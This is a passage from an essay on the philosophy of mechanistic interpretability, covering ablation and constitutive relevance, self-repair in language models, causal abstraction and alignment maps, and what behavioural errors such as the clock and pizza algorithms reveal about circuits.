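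| Stimulate the part | Current in the neuron makes the worm back away | The head's "Mary" activation, inserted into a run on another sentence, raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Give the input and record the part | The neuron fires as the worm backs away | The head attends to "Mary" as the model comes to prefer "Mary" |

The matching condition requires the activity to be of the same kind, and within overlapping ranges, in all three experiments. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make the neuron fire so much that it dies. But brushing never kills the neuron, because it produces lower firing rates than those that cause death.

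This condition is hard to meet in networks. Zero ablation may give a head an output that it never has on real text. An interchange intervention does better, because the new activation comes from a real input. But it may still not meet the condition, because the combination of activations after an ablation may be one that no input can produce, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

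### Has constitution become causation?

Craver, Glennan and Povich say their experiments work because constitutive relevance *is* causal betweenness. The part is a constituent because the input affects it and it affects the output.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that this gives up both aims of the original theory. The first aim was to treat constitution as something other than causation, but the new experiments only look for intermediate causes. They also point out that a tap on the head doesn't change how the worm responds to taps, and that changing this would take something like rewiring its brain. Likewise, if a behaviour is what GPT-2 small outputs across a range of inputs, choosing a different sentence from that range doesn't change the behaviour. The second aim was to separate constituents from everything else, but the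 new test is only a sufficient condition, so a part that fails it may still be a constituent.

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, draws a similar conclusion from classic experiments on the action potential. She argues that the experiments establish causal mediation, meaning that one variable affects another through a third, and that they do not require a further relation of constitution. She doesn't think this undermines mechanistic explanation, which in her view gets its power from good methods for investigating causal structure at several scales.

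The charge looks correct, but it matters little for interpretability. Rushing and Nanda give "causal mediation analysis" as another name for activation patching, so researchers already describe their experiments as tests of mediation. They also know which heads are parts of the model without running any experiment. Losing a test for irrelevance is a bigger problem for them, because a circuit diagram implies that the omitted heads do not matter.

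Baumgartner and Casini also argue that the experiments can give a false positive. Suppose the input can reach the output by two routes, one of them through a part Φ. Φ responds to the input only in background 3, while the output responds to Φ only in backgrounds 1 and 2. Each experiment then succeeds in some background, although the input never affects the output through Φ. An interpretability researcher could make this mistake by ablating a head on one family of sentences and recording it on another. Baumgartner and Casini suggest keeping the background fixed and blocking the other route. Path patching serves much the same purpose.

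Their own theory of constitution, No De-Coupling, turns the fat-handedness objection into a definition. A constituent belongs to a minimal set of the phenomenon's parts such that everything that changes the phenomenon also changes something in the set. This must remain true however many further causes researchers consider. The theory distinguishes constitution from causation and constituents from non-constituents, but its classifications are inductive, because someone may always find a new cause that changes the phenomenon without changing anything in the set.

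The two sides disagree about parts that contribute to a behaviour without changing during it. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that connects the pedal arms. Removing the bracket makes pedalling useless, but pedalling doesn't change it, and nobody can drive the bicycle forward by stimulating it. Craver and colleagues count it as a component that their experiments cannot detect. Baumgartner and Casini answer that something the input doesn't affect is not causally *between* input and output. They add that counting standing conditions as constituents would make gravity and oxygen constituents of almost everything.

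A head can resemble the bracket if later components rely on its average output as a fixed offset. Mean ablation never reveals this contribution, while zero ablation may make the head look important even if it does nothing specific to the task.

### Parts with backups

Redundancy is the other case that Craver and colleagues say their experiments can miss. Either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself, so removing one makes little difference unless doctors put the system under heavy strain. Yet both kidneys were regulating the concentration before the removal.

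Similarly, the backup name movers in the language model GPT-2 small take over when the regular ones are gone. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation beyond that circuit. They tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and compared two effects. The *direct effect* is the change in the answer's logit when every other component keeps its original output, while the *total effect* is the change when later components can respond.

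They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that this kind of compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

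A toy model from the same paper shows why a total effect of zero is so hard to interpret. Let u be the input, let a component output x = u, and let the final output be

y = x + f(x, u).

Suppose a network's output is y = x + f, where x is the contribution of one component and f that of a later component. In the intact network, x = u and f = 0, but f becomes u if anything changes x. Setting x to 0 then has no effect on y, even though x supplied all of y in the intact network. Now suppose instead that f = −x, so the later component always cancels x. Ablating x again has no effect, because y is always 0. Measuring y after ablating x therefore can't distinguish a component that supplies all of the output from one whose contribution is always cancelled.

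Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They measured this for the heads of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training text, and tested other models as well. Many heads in late layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Removing a head sometimes raised the logit.

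Some of this "repair" comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves every remaining contribution larger. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, this happened 91% of the time when Rushing and Nanda substituted an output from other text, 99% with mean ablation and every time with zero ablation. They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers, though they call the figure a rough guide. They came to think that much of the repair they saw might be a side effect of the ablation, although they had first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose.

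*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the intact network already has the capacity to compensate for changes in a head's output. Deleting that output, averaging it and resampling it are different doses of the same treatment, and the size of the dose varies with the prompt. On this view, ablation crudely reveals how later components were already disposed to respond. According to the paper, ablation can both understate a component's importance and misidentify what it did.

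### What ablation shows about relevance

Craver's original criterion would not settle whether a name mover head is part of the behaviour if the network fully compensates for its removal. The head responds to the task, so it satisfies condition 3, but removing it doesn't change the behaviour, so it fails condition 2. Leaving the question open seems too cautious, because the head was supplying the answer before it was removed.

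Experimenters on networks can get around this problem, as surgeons cannot, by removing a name mover while holding the backups at the activations they had in the intact run. Measuring the direct effect means holding every other component fixed in this way. McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation may help decide which component to credit. In that theory, an event can be a cause even if the effect would have happened anyway, provided the effect depends on it once certain other facts are held as they actually were. The name mover is a cause of the answer by this standard. However, the direct effect is not a general measure of relevance, because it includes only what a component adds directly to the logits. In the Chinchilla model, for example, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

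The backup heads are a harder case because, unlike the second kidney, they are mostly idle. They don't move the name on ordinary test sentences, and ablating them one at a time has little effect. Read literally, Craver's criterion implies that their name-moving is irrelevant, but Wang and colleagues included them in the circuit.

His phrase "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation" resolves most of the conflict. The backups are part of the answer if the question is why GPT-2 small still names Mary after someone disables the name movers, but not if it is how the model names her on a normal run. The term "backup" also describes these heads only relative to the test sentences. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also move names on other text with nothing ablated, and that they begin to do so on the test sentences when given the input that the regular name movers receive.

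Removing a head may have a large effect because it puts the model in a state that no text would produce, in which later components malfunction. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" and distinguish it from the loss of the head's own contribution. To show that a head belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter also has to record its activity during the task and check that inserting its normal activation elsewhere has the expected result.

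Rushing and Nanda think compensation is a fairly minor problem for finding circuits, because researchers only have to decide whether a head is in or out, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that partial compensation rarely hides them. They expect some mistakes about borderline heads. The problem can be much worse where compensation is strong, as it is with the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small, excluding the three name movers, and checks where the eight known backups fall in the ranking. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scores 0.60, while ranking them by how much their importance grows once the name movers are ablated scores 0.94.

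To use that method, a researcher has to know which heads to remove first. Otherwise they would have to try combinations of heads, and 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. If two heads that nobody has identified can each do the same job, ablating them one at a time may miss both.

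## Causal abstraction as a relation between levels

An ablation can show that a head matters to an answer without showing what the head computes. Researchers often want to make broader claims, such as that many components of GPT-2 small work together to "find all the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the one that is left". A list of the heads that matter isn't enough to establish whether such a claim is true. Causal abstraction is a formal account of what would make it true. An algorithm correctly describes a network, on this account, if every change to the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network and the two changes have matching results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the idea to brains as well as networks, as an account of what it takes for a system to implement a computation.

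### Causal models and interventions

A causal model M consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables, called its "parents". If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, all the values can be computed in order, starting from the inputs, and Run(M) is the complete list of these values.

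Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to test infants and animals for abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects, say two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being same or different. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons have not managed it. An obvious algorithm for the task has seven variables:

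- A1, A2, A3 and A4 are the four objects, each coded as 0 or 1.
- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, and otherwise 0.
- B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and otherwise 0.
- C, the answer, is 1 ("yes") if B1 = B2, and otherwise 0 ("no").

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For instance, if we set B2 to 1, it no longer depends on A3 and A4, but C depends on B2 as before. We write M_i for the model that results from intervention i. A neural network is also a causal model, whose variables are neurons and whose mechanisms are determined by the weights. An interchange intervention on the network is a hard intervention whose constants come from a run on another input.

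### When two models match

Let L be a detailed, low-level model, such as a network, and let H be a simpler, high-level one, such as the algorithm above. Two maps relate them. The map τ (tau) takes each complete state of L to the state of H that it counts as. The map ω (omega) takes each intervention on L, from some chosen set, to an intervention on H. Both maps may leave some low-level cases undefined, but every high-level state and every high-level intervention in the chosen sets needs a low-level counterpart. The pair (τ, ω) is an *exact transformation* if, for every low-level intervention i in the set,

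τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

An experimenter gets the left side by intervening on the network, letting it run and translating the result, and the right side by translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. The two results must be the same. If the only interventions are choices of input, this requires only that the two models have the same ordinary behaviour. The definition becomes demanding when the interventions also include changes to the inner variables, because the models must then agree on what *would* happen if those variables had other values.

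An exact transformation can still use a strange τ, in which every neuron helps to determine every high-level variable. *Constructive abstraction* is a special case in which each high-level variable X has its own set of low-level variables, Π_X, and a map π_X from the values of that set to the values of X. The sets must not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none of them. Together, the maps π_X make up the alignment map, which determines what each pattern of activations counts as. H is a constructive abstraction of L if this alignment map yields an exact transformation.

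### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that implements the same-or-different algorithm. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. Each unit after the inputs applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first hidden layer compares the members of each pair:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

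Let p = h1 + h2 and q = h3 + h4. On an ordinary run, p is the size of the difference between x1 and x2, and q is the size of the difference between x3 and x4. The second layer computes

k1 = ReLU(p − q), k2 = ReLU(q − p), k3 = p, k4 = q

and the output is

y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99k3 − 0.99k4) = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

The +0.99 that Geiger and colleagues print for the last two weights seems to be a misprint. With a plus sign, two pairs that both differ would give y = 1.98, which their alignment maps to "no". They took the example from a larger network in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), *Causal Abstraction*, and the formula for that network subtracts the corresponding terms.

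The alignment matches each input x to the corresponding A. It assigns h1 and h2 to B1, which counts as 1 if they are equal, and h3 and h4 to B2 in the same way. C counts as 1 if y ≤ 0, so an output of zero means "yes" and a positive output means "no". The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. With inputs of 0 and 1, there are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | Answer |
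|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The input (1, 1, 0, 1) falls in the second row. Its first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the network's answer is "no". If we replace h1 and h2 with their values from an input where x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and leave h3 and h4 unchanged, the first layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), which makes p and q both 1. The sum inside the last ReLU is then −1.98, so y = 0 and the answer changes to "yes".

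The algorithm predicts this change. Originally B1 was 1 and B2 was 0, so C was 0. The patched values of h1 and h2 are unequal, which counts as setting B1 to 0, and with both B's at 0, C is 1. The algorithm also predicts the result of every other interchange intervention on the first layer. The output depends only on p and q, and activations taken from a real input always leave each of them at 0 or 1, so the table covers every case.

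The match has a limited range, though. Suppose the inputs can be any numbers and both pairs differ, with p greater than q. The right answer is "yes", but the network answers "no" whenever p − q > 0.99(p + q), which simplifies to p > 199q. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), for example, p is 200, q is 1 and y is again 0.01. Weights closer to −1 would raise the limit (−0.999 gives a factor of 1,999) but would not remove it.

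The alignment can also fail inside the network. If an experimenter sets both h1 and h2 to 1, the alignment counts them as equal, and therefore as "same". But the network adds them to get p = 2 and classifies the pair as different. No input produces this combination, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. Geiger and colleagues exclude such cases by restricting constructive abstraction to activations that can occur on some input. This restriction is reasonable, but it means that a perfect match does not show how the network responds to activations outside that set.

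### Translating before grouping

Experimenters who trained a network on this same task could not find a constructive abstraction of the network, because no separate sets of neurons carried B1 and B2. They did find the algorithm after rotating the activations of a hidden layer. Rotation helps when, for example, one variable is the sum of two neurons' activations and another is their difference. Neither neuron carries either variable by itself, but turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each variable its own axis.

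Geiger and colleagues call any reversible recoding of this kind a *translation*. A translation loses no information, because one can recover the original activations. H is an *abstraction-under-translation* of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. They propose that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction-under-translation of the system, and they leave open whether implementation requires anything more.

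Changing one rotated coordinate changes several neurons by amounts that depend on their current activations, so interventions can no longer just fix neurons at constants. The theory therefore allows operations that rewrite mechanisms in more general ways, provided they remain modular, which roughly means that an experimenter can still change one translated variable without disturbing the others.

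If any reversible recoding is acceptable, the condition is easy to meet. For example, suppose a circuit answers the same-or-different question in one step. A variable D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies it. Another variable, D1, checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on D1. This circuit never checks the second pair separately. Yet one can define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise. If the first pair matches and the answer is "no", the second pair must differ, so B2 is 0. The recoding is reversible and gives exactly the two-step algorithm. Setting B1 to 1 amounts to both fixing D1 at 1 and rewiring D2 so that it checks only the second pair. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit uses the two-step method.

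### Measuring a match and learning the map

A trained network may match an algorithm only approximately, so researchers need a score. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy. An experimenter picks a "base" input and one or more "source" inputs, replaces part of the base run with the corresponding part of a source run, and makes the same replacement in the algorithm. The score is

interchange intervention accuracy = share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

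When the base and the source are always the same input, the replacement changes nothing, and the score measures only the network's agreement with the algorithm on ordinary inputs. The score also depends on how the experimenter samples the inputs, and it compares only outputs. *Causal Abstraction* describes a hand-built network that takes any of three shapes in each of four positions, which makes 81 possible inputs. Replacing both inner variables at once requires one base and two sources, which gives 531,441 combinations, and the network gets a perfect score by agreeing with the algorithm on all of them.

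For a trained network, researchers usually have to search for the alignment. The standard method, distributed alignment search, learns a reversible recoding φ (phi) of a layer's activations:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many recoded coordinates will stand for each high-level variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply φ to the layer's activations in both runs.
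3. Replace the coordinates for one variable in the base run with those from the source run.
4. Undo the recoding with φ⁻¹, and let the network finish the base run from there.
5. Adjust φ to raise the probability of the output that the algorithm gives after the same replacement.

Repeating this over many inputs trains φ without changing the network's weights. The experimenter then measures interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples. In the original method, φ was an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method relies almost entirely on the final output. If φ makes the outputs match, researchers take this as sufficient evidence that the coordinates it selects carry the algorithm's variables.

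### From rocks to random networks

Philosophers worried about permissive maps long before researchers began training them. An early account of computation held that a physical system implements a program if its states map onto the program's states so that the transitions correspond. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes implementation trivial. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If one labels its first state with the program's first state, its second with the program's second, and so on, the rock counts as running the program.

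David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the requirements on the map were too weak. A program's states have parts, and on his account each part needs a counterpart in the physical system, and the counterparts must have the same causal relations to each other as the parts do. These relations include what would happen in states the system never enters. Labeling the rock's states gives no reason to expect that the rock meets this requirement. Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's requirement exact, and patching is a way to test it.

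Sutter and colleagues proved that this is still not enough when φ can be any reversible recoding. Their theorem concerns a network and an algorithm that satisfy five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
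4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, there is always some φ that makes the algorithm match the network perfectly, as long as the interventions use only values that real inputs can produce. Every algorithm for a task therefore matches every network of this kind that performs the task. This result is far more general than earlier work, in which researchers aligned several algorithms to one network.

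The result depends largely on the second and third assumptions. Because the activations preserve everything about the input, φ can recover any variable the algorithm might compute from it. Because some activation produces each possible output, the altered coordinates can always make the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the resulting map as an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires complete information about the network and its activations. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

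They therefore tested how much a map could learn in practice. They used three kinds of φ: the identity, which leaves each neuron as it is; linear maps; and non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks. The first test was the same-or-different task, with each object coded as four numbers. In a trained network, the non-linear maps matched the two-step algorithm with close to perfect accuracy in every layer. The linear maps matched it well in early layers but much less well in the third, which on its own could suggest that B1 and B2 have disappeared by then.

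More surprisingly, the most complex non-linear map also reached over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights. The effect was even stronger for indirect object identification, where the algorithm had a single inner variable that recorded whether the two names occurred in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained Pythia language models of several sizes, and less closely with two small trained models that could not do the task.

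The theorem does not cover the untrained networks, because they violate its fifth assumption. When the base and source are the same input, replacing the base's coordinates with the source's changes nothing, whatever the map φ is. A network that gives the wrong answer for that input will still give it after the intervention, so it cannot match a correct algorithm under every intervention. It can still score highly if the test contains few cases where the base and source are the same. When they differ, φ probably does the task in the network's place, by computing the right answer from the activations and replacing them with values that make the network output it.

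Researchers adopted causal methods partly to avoid this problem. Probing, an older method, trains a separate classifier to read a property from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare it to reading a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could do this, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. They recommend interventions because these test whether the network *uses* the information. Sutter and colleagues' results show that a sufficiently flexible map can reintroduce the problem, because intervening through it may change the output in the right way even if the network never used the variable by itself.

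One of the three algorithms for the same-or-different task copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed at around 50% with every kind of φ. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the activations seem to encode the first object.

### Which maps should count?

The most direct reply is to allow only simple maps, which in practice means linear ones. Besides being convenient, this restriction favors variables that the network is more likely to use, because later layers can easily read information that is available through a linear map. Pythia-410M's training also fits this idea. The model began to learn indirect object identification only around step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear φ gave near-perfect accuracy from the start of training. The accuracy of the linear map rose roughly in line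 with the model's own performance.

But some networks encode variables non-linearly. In some small networks trained to repeat sequences, a vector's direction encodes which symbol occurred and its magnitude encodes the position, so symbols at different positions lie at different depths, like layers of an onion. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although some features of such models need several dimensions at once. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear encoding is already strong.

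Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, while those who allow any map can match a network to almost any algorithm. The method cannot settle whether encoding is linear, because its results depend on which assumption the researcher has built into φ. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear encoding for their own task but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Their linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned some of the task. Researchers working on probing faced the same trade-off between a classifier's power and what its success shows, and never resolved it.

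Another suggestion is to require that the vehicles the map picks out have content fixed independently of the map. If the network represents whether the second pair matches, an algorithm with a variable for this has a better claim to be the right one than an algorithm without it. But many philosophers think an inner vehicle has its content because of its causal role. On this view, h3 and h4 in the small network represent "these two are the same" because they play the part of B2. We would then need to know the right algorithm before we could assign the content, so the content could not help us choose the algorithm. The suggestion works only with a theory of representation that draws on something other than causal role, such as how the vehicle developed in training.

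Geiger and colleagues respond differently. They accept the permissive definition of implementation, partly because such a map gives perfect control over the network for every "what if" question that can be answered using the algorithm. They think this is enough to explain one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs in one network. But people usually also want to predict what the network will do on untried inputs or after more training. Geiger and colleagues think many true claims of implementation explain little because they are useless for this.

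In one of their examples, a child succeeds at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If she follows the two-step method and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If she fails, the original test did not identify a general ability. An experimenter can test a language model similarly by asking whether a price lies between two numbers, then changing the currency from dollars to Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite work that used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables helped predict how models would perform on such variants.

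Sutter and colleagues' own results support testing maps in this way. Their non-linear maps worked on new sentences of the same kind, but accuracy was low when the training and test sentences shared no names. A map that captured how the model handles names in general should also have worked on names it was not trained on.

Generalisation is a better standard than linearity because it does not require anyone to know in advance how networks encode information. But maps generalise to different degrees. A map that works on new sentences can still fail on new names, and one that works on new names can fail in a new language. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm should therefore specify the range of inputs and interventions for which the claim holds. The claim about the small network, for example, holds only up to a factor of 199.

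### Upward and downward abstraction

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) restate these definitions in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies processes and how they combine. They treat an abstraction as a relation between the queries one can put to two models. A *downward abstraction* maps each high-level query to a low-level one, while an *upward abstraction* maps low-level queries to high-level ones. In both, τ still translates low-level values to high-level ones.

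The small network has examples of both. "How does C depend on the inputs and on B1, if someone sets B1?" maps down to the same question about y, with h1 and h2 in place of B1. This query is about the model's structure and involves no particular value. "What happens if h1 is 1 and h2 is 0?" and "What happens if h1 is 0 and h2 is 1?" both map up to "What happens if B1 is 0?" Specific interventions map more naturally upwards because several low-level interventions can correspond to the same high-level one.

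Exact transformations are upward abstractions. Researchers usually present constructive abstraction as upward too, but Lorenz and Tull argue that it is more fundamentally downward, because its essential part is assigning low-level variables to each high-level one. Any downward abstraction also has a corresponding upward one.

In "upward abstraction" and "downward abstraction", the direction is that in which queries are mapped, not the direction of inference. Downward inference means reasoning from a network's behaviour to claims about the circuit behind it, and upward inference means reasoning from a circuit to claims about behaviour. A downward abstraction does not justify a downward inference, because establishing the abstraction requires access to the low-level model, which someone who infers a circuit from behaviour alone does not have.

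### Is a causal abstraction a reduction?

In the small network, the alignment map can serve as the bridge law that Nagelian reduction needs. The high-level law is that C is 1 exactly when B1 = B2. The map translates "B1 = B2" into "p and q are both zero or both non-zero", and "C is 1" into "y ≤ 0". When the inputs are 0 or 1, the weights imply that y is 0 in exactly those cases. The high-level law therefore follows from the weights and the map.

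Fodor's objection from multiple realisation has little force within this one network. The value "different" has two realisations in the first layer, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the condition h1 ≠ h2 covers both without an arbitrary list. The weights, unlike the algorithm, also explain where the law fails, which is at ratios above 199. Reductionists often cite this as a strength of successful reductions, because the lower-level theory corrects the higher-level one as well as entailing it. The objection regains its force when one compares networks, because a second network may need a quite different map. The result is then a separate reduction for each network rather than a single reduction of the algorithm.

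The strongest reason to deny that this is a reduction is that the map, the supposed bridge law, is often built using the theory it is meant to help derive. Chemists, by contrast, had evidence that baking soda is NaHCO₃ apart from the cooks' law they used it to explain. *Causal Abstraction* describes a common way of aligning the inner variables, in which the network and the algorithm run on the same input and whatever activations occur count as whatever values the algorithm has. Distributed alignment search likewise trains φ to reproduce the algorithm's outputs. Zhang's requirement that a lower-level account be specifiable independently of what it explains rules out bridge laws built in these ways.

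A map built in this way can still fail. No map exists if two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm assigns them different values. Interventions might also give the wrong results. But the first problem cannot arise if every input produces different activations, and with an unrestricted φ the theorem rules out the second too. A derivation that works equally well for every rival algorithm gives no reason to accept any of them. For an alignment map to serve as a bridge law, researchers therefore need evidence beyond the match they trained it to produce, such as success on names or currencies not used in training.

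Even with a good map between levels, the higher-level explanation is still needed. Millière and Buckner argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one enormous function, would not by itself explain what the model does in a particular context. Nagel's reductionist can accept this, because people can keep using a law after it has been derived. But the argument counts against the stronger view that higher-level explanations are only temporary substitutes for lower-level ones.

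Whether a causal abstraction is a reduction therefore depends on both the map between levels and the sense of "reduction". If the map is simple and holds for inputs that were not used to find it, the abstraction reduces one algorithm to one network, in Nagel's sense, over a stated range. Lorenz and Tull define a stronger relation, component-level abstraction, which is closer to what Nagel had in mind. It requires each high-level mechanism to have its own low-level counterpart, in addition to the match between queries about the whole model. They believe the idea is new for causal models, and they leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

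## What behaviour shows about the circuit behind it

Causal abstraction tests a claim about a network by changing its activations. Researchers often can't start there, either because they can only send the model text and read its replies, or because they have every weight but don't know which of several hundred attention heads to examine first. They then rely on downward inference, from behaviour to the circuit behind it.

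A high score on a task supports few claims about the circuit behind it, because many different circuits could produce the same score. Behaviour also includes the network's errors and the probabilities it gives to answers it doesn't choose, which can rule out some of these circuits.

### What errors can rule out

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the example of a cash register. Someone who knows only that the register adds correctly can't tell whether it uses decimal, binary or Roman numerals. Its mistakes would be more informative. Suppose it loses the first carry in every sum. For 89 + 12, it will print 91 if it works in decimal and 85 if it works in binary, so one wrong receipt rules out one of the two.

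*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that interpretability researchers neglect evidence of this kind. They often present their work as the alternative to studying behaviour, but most of their experiments ablate or patch a component and then measure the effect on behaviour. The usual contrast between the two approaches is therefore misleading at best. The paper recommends behavioural studies that go beyond benchmark scores by mapping unexpected behaviour in edge cases, finding where performance breaks down, and testing for "signatures" of an algorithm, which are patterns in the outputs that distinguish it from rival algorithms.

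Researchers can also be wrong about what the circuit has to explain. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish what a system does from the capacity behind it. A network that separates pictures of cats and dogs from pictures of objects may have a general representation of animals, or it may rely on backgrounds that happened to appear with animals in its training data. If it relies on backgrounds, there is no circuit representing "animal" to find. Testing the network on a few pictures of cats in unusual places could reveal this before researchers ablate anything.

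A language model may fail to name a country's capital because it never learned the fact, or because the prompt's wording kept it from retrieving a fact it had learned. Vilas and colleagues presume that these two failures have different mechanisms, so a good account of factual recall should distinguish them.

Evidence about circuits can also guide the study of behaviour. Vilas and colleagues describe "mutual constraints" between Marr's levels, because results at one level can suggest what to look for at another. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood the parts of those circuits much better once they had a theory of the computational steps involved. The lack of such a theory may explain a puzzle about factual recall. Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, yet intervening on those layers did not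 edit the facts as expected. Vilas and colleagues suggest that working out the sequence of steps might have given researchers a more accurate view of what the layers do. This is a guess, since nobody did that research, but the speech example makes it a reasonable one.

Vilas and colleagues add that an algorithm cannot be inferred from a capacity alone. They propose judging any test by how likely it is to reveal that the hypothesised mechanism is absent when it is absent. An accuracy test does badly by this standard whenever a rival algorithm would also achieve perfect accuracy.

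### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues describe the best-known pair of rival circuits. They trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping round at 59 as hours do at 12, and compared two networks that got every sum right by different methods.

Both networks learned to place the numbers around a circle. If w is the angle between successive numbers, the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa). On an ordinary clock face, w is 30°. The first network then used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm:

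1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Add their angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and the formula for the sine is similar.
3. Compare the resulting point with the point for each possible answer c. The logit for c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

The second network used the pizza algorithm:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
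2. Find the midpoint between them. It lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of that line depends only on a + b.
3. Work out which line it is, and score each answer accordingly. The logit for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The lines divide the disc into slices, which give the pizza algorithm its name. The two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a 12-hour face, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both make 1, and the clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7, whose midpoint is near the rim, but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, whose midpoint is much closer to the centre. It fails completely on 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 because the numbers in each pair lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite,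 but the factor can still drop to 0.027, and a little noise may then produce a wrong answer. The trained network avoided such errors by using several circles in parallel. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

They measured the difference between the two networks from the logits of the right answers alone. They grouped the sums by the difference a − b and calculated

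distance irrelevance = average spread of these logits among sums with the same difference ÷ their spread over all sums,

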